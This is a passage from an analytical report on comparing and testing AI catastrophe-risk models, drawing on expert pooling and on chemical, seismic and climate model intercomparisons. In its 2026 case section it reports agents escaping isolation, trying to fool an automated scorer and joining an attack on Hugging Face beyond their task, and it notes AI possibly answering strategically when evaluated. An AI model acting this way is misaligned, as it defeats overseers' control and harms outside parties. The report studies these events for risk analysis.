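Averaging experts' probabilities can also change the structure of a model. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, give an example with two events that both experts consider independent. The first expert gives each event a probability of 0.5, while the second gives them 0.8 and 0.6. The average probability that both events happen is (0.25 + 0.48) ÷ 2 = 0.365, but multiplying the average probabilities of the separate events gives 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.3575. The results differ because the events are no longer independent after averaging. If the first event happens, the second expert looks more likely to be right, and that expert also gives the second event a higher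 probability.

Geometric pooling of the experts' whole distributions avoids this problem for two events, but it can fail when a third event depends on both. Pennock and Wellman prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, no pooling rule can always preserve a Bayesian network's structure, even if every expert agrees on it. So an analyst who averages the networks' tables entry by entry gets a usable network, but it generally won't match the average of the experts' overall beliefs.

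Pooling the steps makes more sense for an analyst who trusts different experts on different questions. Baum and colleagues did this in their own estimate of 0.25. They gave Bostrom's position a weight of 10 percent on containment, 30 percent on safe goals, and 90 percent on whether an AI would keep its original goals. A single weight for each expert's total could not reflect these differences in trust. If the analyst has no such preferences and only wants to know what the experts believe on average, pooling the totals is better because it keeps each expert's answers together.

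### Letting evidence set the weights

*Bayesian model averaging* is an arithmetic mean in which each model's weight depends on how well it predicted what has happened so far. Statisticians developed it because an analyst who picks one model and ignores the rest will be overconfident, as Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, in *Bayesian model averaging*, explain. The formula is:

```
P(catastrophe | data) = sum over all models of
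                        P(model | data) × P(catastrophe | model, data)

P(model | data) = P(data | model) × P(model)
                  ÷ the sum of the same product over all models
```

*P*(model) is a model's weight before any data are observed, often equal for all models. *P*(data | model) is the probability the model assigned to what then happened.

Suppose an analyst starts with equal weights on Carlsmith's original numbers and the superforecasters' medians. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 13.5 percent chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and the superforecasters' imply 10.4 percent. If the damage occurred by 2070, the weight on Carlsmith's numbers would rise to 13.5 ÷ (13.5 + 10.4), or 56 percent. If it did not, the weight would fall to 49 percent.

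Even a trillion-dollar disaster would therefore do little to show which set of numbers is better, because the sets differ mainly in how likely such damage is to lead to catastrophe (38 percent or 2 percent). Settling that would take the catastrophe itself or a series of disasters that people survived. A trillion-dollar disaster would still greatly raise the pooled estimate, to 0.56 × 38 + 0.44 × 2 = 22 percent, because catastrophe is more likely after such damage under both sets.

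Jackson and colleagues suggest Bayesian model averaging for AI risk and point to its success in weather forecasting. AI risk modelers can't check their models against new outcomes every day, as weather forecasters do, because they have no catastrophes to check them against. They could set each model's weight using smaller events, such as cyberattacks, but a model that predicts cyberattacks well may still be wrong about AI takeover.

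According to *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017), the method is optimal if the candidate models between them cover the true process, but that condition is doubtful for AI catastrophe. *Forecast combinations* (2022) adds that the weights ignore correlations between the models' forecasts. If two models give 30 percent and a third gives 1 percent, equal weights produce an average of about 20 percent. If the first two are near copies of each other, the analyst has in effect compared only two views, and their equally weighted average is 15.5 percent.

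### Letting the user set the weights

Without a record of outcomes, someone has to choose how much weight each model gets. In MTAIR's interactive model, the user weights Carlsmith's six premises against the reference-class arguments. For example, the user might have to weight an estimate of 30 percent from the premises against 1 percent from the reference classes.

| Weight on premises : reference classes | Pooled estimate |
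|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 23% |
| 1 : 1 | 15.5% |
| 1 : 3 | 8% |

By changing the weights, the user can get any total between 1 and 30 percent without changing any beliefs about AI. Participants in the workshop on the MTAIR model recommended equal weights, which would have given the reference classes more influence than the default setting did, but neither choice follows from a calculation.

Users can also weight Carlsmith's reviewers individually. Putting all the weight on Daniel Kokotajlo's six answers gives a risk estimate of 44 percent, while Thorstad's give 0.00002 percent. One objection is that the weights rather than the models then determine the result.

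A reader learns more from the two separate estimates and a table like the one above than from any of the pooled figures. One argument for a slider is that people already weigh detailed arguments against general skepticism in their heads, and the slider makes that weighting visible. This is a good reason to show the weights, but it doesn't justify trusting the total.

### Keeping several models

Participants in the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe largely agreed that AI risk research will need several models instead of one, partly because officials ask different questions. A regulator deciding whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold needs a model that is clear about cases close to the threshold. A regulator choosing between safeguards needs one that accurately represents how each safeguard interrupts the path to harm.

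Jackson and colleagues argue that confidence should increase when models of the same risk agree despite being built on different assumptions. But agreement can't support an assumption that the models share. For example, all nine of SaferAI's cyber models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, so agreement among them wouldn't show how much safeguards matter.

When models give different results from the same inputs, the difference can show which structural assumption matters most. Suppose one model gives 2 percent on the assumption that people will respond to early accidents, and another gives 20 percent on the assumption that they won't. The average, 11 percent, describes neither case and hides the reason for the difference. Research into how governments respond to accidents would be more useful here than a better pooling rule.

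Models can also agree on what to do while disagreeing about the size of the risk. Here are invented estimates of how much yearly damage from cyberattacks three safeguards would prevent:

| Safeguard | Model 1 (total damage $100 million) | Model 2 (total damage $2 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| A. AI companies screen their users | $50 million | $800 million |
| B. Software companies repair flaws faster | $30 million | $600 million |
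| C. Victims keep better backups | $10 million | $100 million |

The totals differ by a factor of 20, but both models rank safeguard A (screening) first, then B, then C. If all three cost the same and an official can afford only one, the official can choose screening without deciding which total is right. But the ranking doesn't show whether screening is worth its price. If screening costs $100 million a year, it loses money in Model 1 and saves $700 million in Model 2.

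Models can also produce the same ranking because they share a structure. In a model that only multiplies factors, a safeguard that halves one factor halves the total, whatever the other factors are. So two such models will rank safeguards identically if their authors make the same assumptions about how much each safeguard reduces its factor.

Suppose a third model includes criminals who run AI systems on their own computers, where no company can screen them. They cause $700 million of the $1 billion in total damage. Screening that halves the remaining damage prevents $150 million, while faster repairs that cut all damage by 30 percent prevent $300 million. Repairs now rank first, so the first two models may have agreed only because both left out these criminals.

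### Models that cover only part of the risk

A model that covers only some of the routes to a catastrophe usually gives a lower bound on the total risk, because the missing routes can only add to it. Averaging its result with an estimate of the total risk is therefore a mistake. For example, if one model gives 4 percent for takeover by a single AI system and another gives 10 percent for all AI catastrophes, the two estimates may be consistent. Averaging them to 7 percent would lower the second estimate for no reason.

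Averaging two partial totals can even give an impossible answer. Suppose one model gives a 5 percent chance of catastrophe from takeover, and another gives an 8 percent chance of catastrophe from misuse. The average is 6.5 percent, but the chance of at least one of the two can't be lower than the chance of misuse alone. Tammet and colleagues give the limits for such cases:

```
larger of the two ≤ P(at least one) ≤ sum of the two (but never above 1)
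```

The chance of a catastrophe by either route is therefore between 8 and 13 percent. If the two routes are independent, it is 1 − 0.95 × 0.92 = 12.6 percent. If there are routes that neither model covers, these figures are lower bounds on the total chance of a catastrophe.

A partial total may not be a lower bound if the estimates for the included routes are too high. SaferAI's models leave out most kinds of cyberattack, which makes their total estimate of damage too low, but they also assume that defenders do not respond, which could make it too high. An analyst would have to judge which error is larger before treating the total as a lower bound.

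To compare the total from a model that includes only some routes to harm with the total from one that includes them all, the analyst can estimate what share of the risk the included routes make up. If that share is between one-third and two-thirds, a partial total of 4 percent implies a full total of roughly 6 to 12 percent. The share is a guess, but readers can see it and replace it with their own.

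A lower bound can also expose an inconsistency. If a careful model of one route gives 12 percent and someone else's estimate for all routes is 8 percent, the two cannot both be right. Jackson and colleagues consider lower bounds good enough for some purposes, such as deciding which safeguards to fund first. Lower bounds are less suitable for showing that a system is safe, because a regulator who sees a low total can't tell whether the risk is small or the model left most of it out.

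## What have other fields learned from comparing risk models?

Analysts who compare published AI risk models have to take them as they were built. In some older fields, researchers have asked several teams to model the same thing and then studied why the teams' answers differed.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

From 1998 to 2001, seven European teams separately assessed the risks of the same chemical plant in a project called ASSURANCE. The plant's owners kept its identity secret. It could hold 15,000 tonnes of liquid ammonia in a refrigerated tank and another 1,000 tonnes in ten pressurized ones, and a large leak could have sent a poisonous cloud over nearby homes. The teams received the same documents and could visit the site once and question the staff. Each team's analysis had to cover 11 specified accidents.

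*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that estimates of how often these accidents would happen differed by up to four orders of magnitude. For a break in one 10-inch pipe, the estimates ranged from once in 50 million years to once in 2,500 years.

Much of that gap came from what the teams assumed about the pipe's length and use, rather than its reliability. Assumed lengths ranged from 10 to 900 meters, which alone can change the result 90-fold. Some teams assumed the pipe was in use all year and another assumed 20 hours a year, a difference of about 440-fold. The teams also used different databases of equipment failures, or took different numbers from the same database. Some counted valves and flanges as part of the pipe and others didn't.

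The coordinators then fixed many of these facts, such as 10 meters for every pipe and 10 truck deliveries a year, and the teams recalculated. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest in each round.

| Accident | First round | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A 4-inch pipe at a pressurized tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| The arm that unloads ships breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 620 |
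| The arm that unloads trucks breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues write that the remaining differences were mostly one to two orders of magnitude, with the truck arm as the only exception. But in their figures, the gap for the ship arm stayed above two orders of magnitude, and the gap for the truck's tank grew because one team's new estimate was more than 600 times its old one. Lauridsen and colleagues don't explain this increase.

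One team's estimate for the truck arm was 350 times the next highest. The team had split the arm's failure into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. Published data existed only for the first, so the analysts guessed the figures for the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total. Any one of the four causes was enough for a leak, so each additional guess raised the estimate, which is the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy.

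Lauridsen and colleagues rate the definition of the accident as the most important source of uncertainty. For the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that all the ammonia escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the inner tank broke but the concrete wall around it held the liquid, and one assumed a hole covering 40 percent of the roof. The estimated distance at which the cloud could still kill 1 percent of people ranged from 250 to 4,755 meters. This problem will probably be worse for AI modelers, because "loss of control" covers a much wider range of events than "catastrophic rupture".

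Some differences would have remained even with a better definition, because the science was unsettled. When a ship's tank spills ammonia onto water, some of it dissolves and some evaporates, and the teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8 to 60 percent.

The teams agreed more closely on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. Six of them calculated probabilities, and in the first round, four of the six ranked the ship arm accident as the most likely and five ranked the burst truck tank as the least likely. The seventh team counted how many independent failures each accident required, without considering how likely those failures were. It ranked the burst truck tank among the *most* likely accidents because that accident required only one or two failures. Someone who judges an AI system by the number of its safeguards could make the same mistake by ignoring how likely each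 safeguard is to fail.

A shared ranking would not have settled every decision. A planner who wanted to keep homes out of the lethal zone around a pressurized tank would have kept them 570 meters away using one team's results and 3,800 meters away using another's.

AI modelers could copy the two-round design, most easily for misuse. Suppose several teams each modeled ransomware attacks on small companies by criminals using a particular AI system. In the first round, each team would make its own assumptions. In the second, they would all use the same number of criminal groups, number of attempts and definition of a successful attack. Any remaining gap between their results would be better evidence that they disagree about what the AI system adds.

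The exercise would also show how far to trust each team's error range. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on system reliability, in which individual teams reported ranges much narrower than the spread of estimates between teams. The bowtie model's narrow range for loss of control may also understate the uncertainty.

### Two studies of earthquakes at nuclear plants

In the 1980s, the US Geological Survey advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that an earthquake like the one that struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 might happen elsewhere on the East Coast. Two groups then estimated the yearly chance that the ground would shake harder than a given level at individual nuclear plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 sites, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) covered most of the same ones.

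Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, so Livermore and EPRI both relied on experts. Livermore questioned its experts one by one and combined their answers. EPRI organized its earthquake-source experts into teams, while its own analysts chose and weighted the models of how shaking spreads.

The studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but Livermore's mean estimates were consistently higher, often by a large factor. A National Research Council panel that reviewed this history in 1997 attributes the high means partly to arithmetic averaging, in which the largest estimates dominate. *Seismic Working Group Meeting Of March 11 1991* records that one expert's model of ground motion dominated the upper end of Livermore's results. Critics doubted that the model fitted recordings from the East.

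Livermore first traced the gap to technical causes. The two groups had used different minimum earthquake sizes and different models of ground motion, and only Livermore had corrected for local soil. The panel comments that this explained the gap but not why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs. Researchers at Livermore later traced the gap to how the groups had questioned their experts. Once they allowed for this, the panel says, the difference between the means shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors.

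In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) write more cautiously that no completely satisfactory explanation emerged for the differences between seismic hazard studies. But they too conclude that the differences come more from procedure than from earth science.

### A procedure for representing disagreement

In 1993, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Electric Power Research Institute and the Department of Energy set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, whose members were Budnitz and his six coauthors. The sponsors wanted a procedure clear enough that different organizations could apply it independently and get comparable results.

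The committee found that earlier studies had confused the experts about their job, so it separated three roles:

- A *proponent* argues for one model or interpretation.
- An *evaluator* weighs all the competing interpretations, including those the evaluator dislikes.
- An *integrator* combines the evaluations into one distribution and takes responsibility for it.

One person can play several roles, but not at the same time. The committee also described four levels of effort. At the simplest level, an integrator reviews the literature. At the most demanding, a small team runs a panel of experts through workshops and private interviews, while independent reviewers watch the process from an early stage.

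*Use of Technical Expert Panels* (1998), a shorter article by the committee, describes four ways experts can agree. They can all believe the same value or the same probability distribution. They can also agree that a combined distribution fairly represents the panel, or that it fairly represents the whole informed scientific community. The committee aims for the last of these, which it considers potentially the easiest to reach. Two seismologists who will never accept each other's models may still agree on how many of their colleagues take each model seriously. The combined distribution should cover "the center, the body, and the range" of views that the community would hold if all its members had studied the question.

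This aim changes how a panel treats an extreme view. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would strike throughout the Northeast. If a panel of five weighted its members equally, that view would get a weight of one-fifth. But if the panel, including the expert, agreed that only one seismologist in a hundred would support the view, the integrator could give it a weight of 1 percent. If the other experts put the probability at 0.1 percent, the weighted average would then fall from about 20 percent to about 1.1 percent.

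The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012) still builds on the procedure 15 years later and reports that analysts have used it for many studies of natural hazards. This shows that regulators find it workable, but not that its estimates are more accurate, because a procedure can lead two panels to agree without making either panel's estimate more accurate.

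The separate roles would transfer well to AI. In the reviews of Carlsmith's report, each reviewer gave a personal probability for each premise, but nobody had to estimate how informed people in general would answer. A panel that followed the committee's method could, for example, hear Carlsmith and Soares as proponents on the difficulty of alignment, then ask each member for both kinds of estimate.

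The weighting would be much harder to transfer, because it requires agreement on who belongs to the informed community. Seismologists can largely agree on who is a seismologist. For AI takeover, the community might consist of alignment researchers, machine-learning engineers or superforecasters, and these groups give very different answers. A view with a weight of 1 percent in one group could be the majority view in another, so whoever decided which people to include would largely determine the result.

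### One experiment for many climate models

Climate scientists avoid some of these problems by agreeing on the experiment before anyone runs a model. In a *model intercomparison project*, every group runs the same experiment and submits its results in the same form. The first to coordinate climate models in this way began in 1989. A new one, AIMIP, compares AI models that simulate the atmosphere over decades. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, describe the rules, which six groups followed with eight models:

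| Part of the experiment | Rule |
|---|---|
| Task | Simulate the global atmosphere from 1979 to 2024 |
| Training data | Only ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and only for 1979 to 2014 |
| Shared inputs | The same monthly sea temperatures and sea ice |
| Repetition | Five runs per model, to show natural variability |
| Test on unseen years | Compare the results for 2015 to 2024 with ERA5 |
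| Test on unseen conditions | Repeat the simulation with the sea surface 2 and 4 degrees warmer |
| Output | Temperature, humidity and wind at seven pressure levels, with standard names and units |

Groups could design their models however they liked, except that none could use carbon dioxide levels as an input. These levels rise steadily, so a model could use them to infer the date and memorize when past events such as El Niños happened.

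*Introducing AIMIP* (Henn, 2026) reports that AI climate models reproduced the average climate of the past well and typically beat a conventional physics-based model. Some also tracked the historical warming trend, but others greatly underestimated it. When the models were given a much warmer sea surface, their predictions diverged, and some looked physically implausible. Models that agreed about the past could therefore still disagree about conditions outside their training data.

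In a similar protocol for AI misuse, every team could model the same AI system, attackers and defenses, and report the probability of each step and the expected yearly damage in the same units. The protocol could also include an equivalent of the four-degree test, such as the hypothetical system in SaferAI's cyber models that solves every benchmark task. Teams might agree on the damage from today's AI but differ by a factor of 100 on the hypothetical system, which would show where their structural assumptions start to matter.

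### Collecting whatever arrives

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, collects emission scenarios from research teams. These are simulations of how the economy, energy use and greenhouse gas emissions might develop, usually up to 2100. The IPCC's working group on reducing emissions accepts any scenarios that cover the basic indicators and are consistent with historical data. Nappo (2026) explains in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* that the collection isn't designed in advance and that the group doesn't limit how many scenarios can come from one model.

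The number of scenarios that show a result is therefore weak evidence of how likely the result is. Suppose one team submits 80 scenarios that rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air, and four other teams each submit five that do not. Then 80 percent of the collection relies on carbon removal, though four of the five teams left it out. Nappo adds that the collection can miss important possibilities if nobody submits them.

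The IPCC keeps scenario submission open because it has to stay neutral on policy. A group that selected scenarios would have to decide whose visions of the future deserve attention. Nappo leans toward reform but warns that a more selective approach carries political risks.

Published estimates of AI risk are a collection of the same kind. Many use Carlsmith's six-premise model, including those from his reviewers, the superforecasters and MTAIR's interactive model. If most totals in such a collection fall below 10 percent, this may be because most authors started from the same chain of required steps. A planned comparison can reduce this problem but doesn't remove it. For example, AIMIP's eight models include two closely related pairs, and all eight were trained on the same data.

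### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The ammonia plant was a defined object, so when the teams disagreed about the length of a pipe, someone could in principle have measured it. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers have no complete blueprint to check. With a takeover model there is even less to measure, because it concerns systems that may not exist yet. The organizers of a comparison could remove misunderstandings by giving every team the same description of an imaginary system, but any agreement between the teams would then be only about that description.

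Climate modelers can compare a simulated decade with the recorded one and discover that a model underestimates warming. Seismologists have few large eastern earthquakes to study, but they have recordings of smaller ones. People who model AI misuse also have some records to check against, because criminals attack companies every year and some of the damage is recorded. Testing a takeover model is more like AIMIP's four-degree test, for which Henn and colleagues say there is no definitive ground truth. Climate modelers can still judge whether a result from that test is plausible by comparing it with models built on the laws of physics, but nobody has comparable laws for how an AI system would pursue power or how governments would respond.

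Comparisons of AI risk models would also have to be faster. ASSURANCE took three years to study a plant that could be treated as unchanging. SaferAI's cyber models cover only the next 12 months, so they would be obsolete long before a three-year comparison ended.

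## Can these models be tested, and what must be published to compare them?

Flood modelers can compare their predictions with records of past floods, but AI risk modelers have no past AI catastrophes to compare theirs with. Jackson and colleagues point out that people build AI risk models to avoid the events that would test them.

Waiting to see whether a disaster happens would be a weak test of a risk estimate, even for smaller disasters. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If they gain those abilities, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 86 percent at a yearly risk of 1.5 percent and 97 percent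 at 0.3 percent. After ten such years, someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely would still give the higher one a 47 percent chance.

Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk of such attacks. The bound is loose, since even a yearly risk of 26 percent would leave about a one in twenty chance of ten years without an attack.

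### Testing the parts

Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead of its overall estimate. One method is a controlled uplift study, in which researchers give an AI system to some participants but not to others and compare how well the two groups do the same task. They can then compare the result with the model's estimate for that step.

Suppose a model predicts that AI raises a novice's chance of breaking into a network from 30 to 50 percent. If a trial with 100 people in each group found those rates, the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase would run from about 7 to 33 points. With 20 people in each group, it would run from about −10 to 50 points, so the trial could not rule out that AI made no difference. Even a large trial would not measure how many people would attempt a real attack or how much damage they would do. In the clinic example, the number of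 attacking groups, their attempts and the damage per success accounted for 54 percent of the increase in expected damage.

Murray and colleagues propose checking cyber models against yearly losses. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the statistics show no change, the modelers should review it. Smaller effects would be hard to detect, since an extra $100 million in ransomware damage would be only about half a percent of the nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025. Wide estimates are also hard to test. Given the AI available in 2025, SaferAI's 90 percent range for damage from ransomware attacks on small companies runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion, so almost any recorded total would fit it.

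The records have gaps too. Jackson and colleagues write that damage estimates vary greatly between sources, and that the common databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI was involved. As criminals adopt AI for routine work, researchers will also find it harder to observe the attacks made without AI that they need for a baseline.

A modeler can test a model's stability without outside data. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the most important parameters keep their ranking when different experts supply the numbers. They also suggest worrying less about a parameter if large changes in it barely affect the result. In a model that only multiplies probabilities, how much a parameter can change the result depends on how uncertain it is. A step with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9 can change the result by an eighth, while one between 0.01 and 0.1 can change it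 tenfold. A model that passes these tests is more coherent but not necessarily more accurate, because a route the modeler forgot will be missing from every version.

### Two partial tests from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that, by mistake, had no solution. They looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and their main reason for attacking Hugging Face seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. Some joined even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task.

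In December, the UK government's AI Security Institute published results from tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the designers reviewed the network's security and did not deliberately add a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. But the Institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

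The next table matches these events to steps in the takeover and cyber models. The matches are inferences, not findings by the investigators or the Institute.

| Step in a model | Hugging Face break-in | Cyber range |
|---|---|---|
| AI can plan and carry out a long attack | Strong evidence | Strong evidence |
| Alignment is much harder than building an attractive but unsafe system | Some evidence, since agents knowingly went outside their task | None, since the attack was the assigned task |
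| Containment fails | Direct evidence about one developer's isolation of its agents | None |
| Criminals get past a system's safeguards | None | None, since the safeguards were off |
| The attack beats the defenses | Evidence from one real company | Evidence only for a network without active defenders |
| Number of attackers and damage per attack | None | None |
| AI permanently disempowers humanity | None | None |

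How far the break-in should move an estimate depends on how much more likely it was if a premise is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader shares Carlsmith's 40 percent for the premise that alignment is much harder, and thinks an incident like this was 80 percent likely if the premise is true and 50 percent likely if it is false. The 40 percent then rises to 52 percent and, with Carlsmith's other numbers unchanged, his original total rises from 5.1 to 6.6 percent. A reader who thinks the incident was equally likely either way shouldn't change the estimate. Few people wrote down such probabilities in advance, so they can now choose ones that suit the view they already held.

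The incident also doesn't provide a failure rate, because the agents shared information and gave each other tasks, so the 700 attackers were not separate trials. Their failures had a common cause, like those of the two pumps that fail because of the same bad maintenance. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, an analyst could count 700 failures, or 2.3 percent, but could just as reasonably count one failure in one experiment. The bowtie model would not account for this kind of joint failure because it treats its barriers as independent.

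The break-in is mainly evidence that SaferAI's cyber models are missing a route. All nine models start with human attackers, but the break-in had none. Changing the models' parameters could not make them represent an AI system that attacks a company while trying to pass a test.

The evidence about the break-in is also limited. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, and there were so many transcripts that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. Fortune (2026) reports that it covered July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues say it covered June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from July 7 or later.

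If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on the cyber range network were 78 percent, it would have had only about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. A modeler could therefore use 78 percent as a cautious lower estimate, but only for this network under these conditions.

Separate tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra suggest which steps might still limit an attacker. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 100 percent both on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 94 and 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for avoiding detection barely moved, from 51 to 52 percent. If these scores were the probabilities of completing three required steps, the chance of a successful attack would rise from 41 to 52 percent, and only getting better at avoiding detection could raise it further.

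### When a benchmark runs out

SaferAI's models stop at a hypothetical system that can solve every task on Cybench and BountyBench. Once a real system reaches that level, the models' estimates stay the same for any more capable system. For ransomware attacks on small companies, the estimate of the most likely damage would stay at $196 million a year however capable AI became.

This can happen quickly. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute expected its new range to hold out "for a lot longer". Earlier in the year, Claude Mythos Preview became the first system to clear both of the Institute's previous ranges, The Decoder reported. Its results were so far above the earlier trend that forecasts became uncertain.

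Evaluators can replace the old tasks with new ones. A company blog post, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the system scored 100 percent on a benchmark called ExploitBench but 39 percent on a version built from flaws of the previous three months. The new version separates strong systems again, but a modeler can't enter the 39 percent into a model based on the old tasks, because the system would then look weaker than one that had scored 60 percent on the old version. Experts would first have to estimate what each level of the new benchmark means for attackers, which is slow and expensive.

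### Language models as simulated experts

Simulated experts could repeat that work within days. SaferAI tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five expert personas and applying them to the one cyber risk model for which it also had human answers. Murray and colleagues found that Claude's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human estimates on average and never more than 15 percent away. Claude's estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, were up to 70 percent lower. The risk model multiplies these quantities, so if the estimates for groups, attempts and damage were each 70 percent lower, expected damage would be less than 3 percent of the human figure.

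The simulated experts also sometimes expected less uplift from a more capable system, which made no sense given their instructions. The human experts made mistakes too. One gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently ignoring it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. A difference between the two panels' estimates therefore doesn't show which panel is wrong.

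Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked a panel of them to estimate it from the other agents' scores. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the panel's average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for simple averages. But the panel's ranges contained the true score only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark. These results support using language models to predict benchmark scores, but they are weaker evidence that the models can predict how many criminals will take up ransomware.

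Lorenz and Fritz then repeated SaferAI's ransomware questions with their own panels of simulated experts, whose estimates of ransom size differed greatly from those of the human experts. The question was about the average payment by victims who pay, which is $550,000 without AI. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started instead from the average over all victims, $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's panel came within 6 percent of the human median at every level of AI capability. The gap was therefore largely due to the simulated experts overlooking the condition that victims had paid, rather than to different views about AI. The same mistake may have affected SaferAI's simulated experts, who expected ransoms from large companies to fall.

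Giving one language model several personas adds little variety to its estimates. On SaferAI's questions, different personas on the same model differed by 0.5 percentage points after discussion, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.4 points. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and their agreement makes an estimate look more certain than it is. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using first-round answers and differences between language models to judge uncertainty instead.

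Jackson and colleagues warn that the estimates are circular because they come from the same kind of system whose risk is in question. More capable systems may recognize when they are being evaluated, and their answers could become biased or strategic. If an AI system understated the dangers of AI, a low total based on its answers would not be evidence of safety. One compromise is for language models to answer every question and human experts to answer a sample, with extra attention to quantities, where the two have differed most.

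### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced systems to model and estimate systemic risks. According to Jackson and colleagues, Measure 3.3 specifies "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and researchers have not agreed on which methods qualify. Developers therefore have little guidance on whether to use a chain of premises, a Bayesian network or a flowchart without numbers.

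California's Senate Bill 53 defines the outcome more specifically. As Jackson and colleagues summarize it, a catastrophic risk is one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, and developers must publish their assessments. On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed for loss of control, $1 billion scores 61, just inside the lowest category. The dollar threshold is a hundredth of the one in MIT's expert survey, so an estimate of "catastrophic risk" under the California definition could be much higher than one under MIT's, even if both used the same assumptions otherwise.

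Jackson and colleagues find that both sets of rules leave most details of the method open. One developer might estimate the risk over a year and another over a system's lifetime. They might also differ on whether to assume that safeguards work or that attackers get around them. SaferAI's yearly totals would not directly measure risk as California defines it, because they add up many small attacks.

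### What developers disclose

A modeler could use OpenAI's publications on its Astra systems for several steps, including capability. OpenAI defines a "Critical" cyber threshold, which a system reaches if it can either develop working attacks on many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. In a preliminary assessment, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. These statements may be consistent, but a reader can't tell without knowing what each organization means by "hardened".

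For attackers' access, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A modeler would need the success rate per attacker rather than per request, because an attacker can try again after a refusal. If each try had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance could be much lower, because tries are unlikely to be independent and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

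For containment, OpenAI describes monitoring the full activity of its agents, including their written reasoning, and running an alignment evaluation that can block a system before staff use it. To include these safeguards in a model like the bowtie, an analyst would have to estimate how often the monitoring would miss an attack and whether the evaluation would miss the systems behind those attacks.

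### A reporting list

The table lists what an author could publish about a model so that others can compare it with their own. The list is a synthesis, and the last column gives the source of each item.

| Item | What to publish | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | A definition precise enough for two people to agree on whether the event happened | Synthesis; vague definitions were the main source of uncertainty in the ammonia plant comparison |
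| Horizon | Start and end dates, with figures for intermediate dates if the risk changes over time | Synthesis |
| Structure | A diagram of all the steps and how they connect, including every AND and OR | Jackson and colleagues, who stress the value of sharing structure |
| Conditional wording | The exact question for each step, including what the expert should assume | Lorenz and Fritz, from the ransom question |
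| Sources | The evidence for each parameter and the author's confidence in it | Jackson and colleagues |
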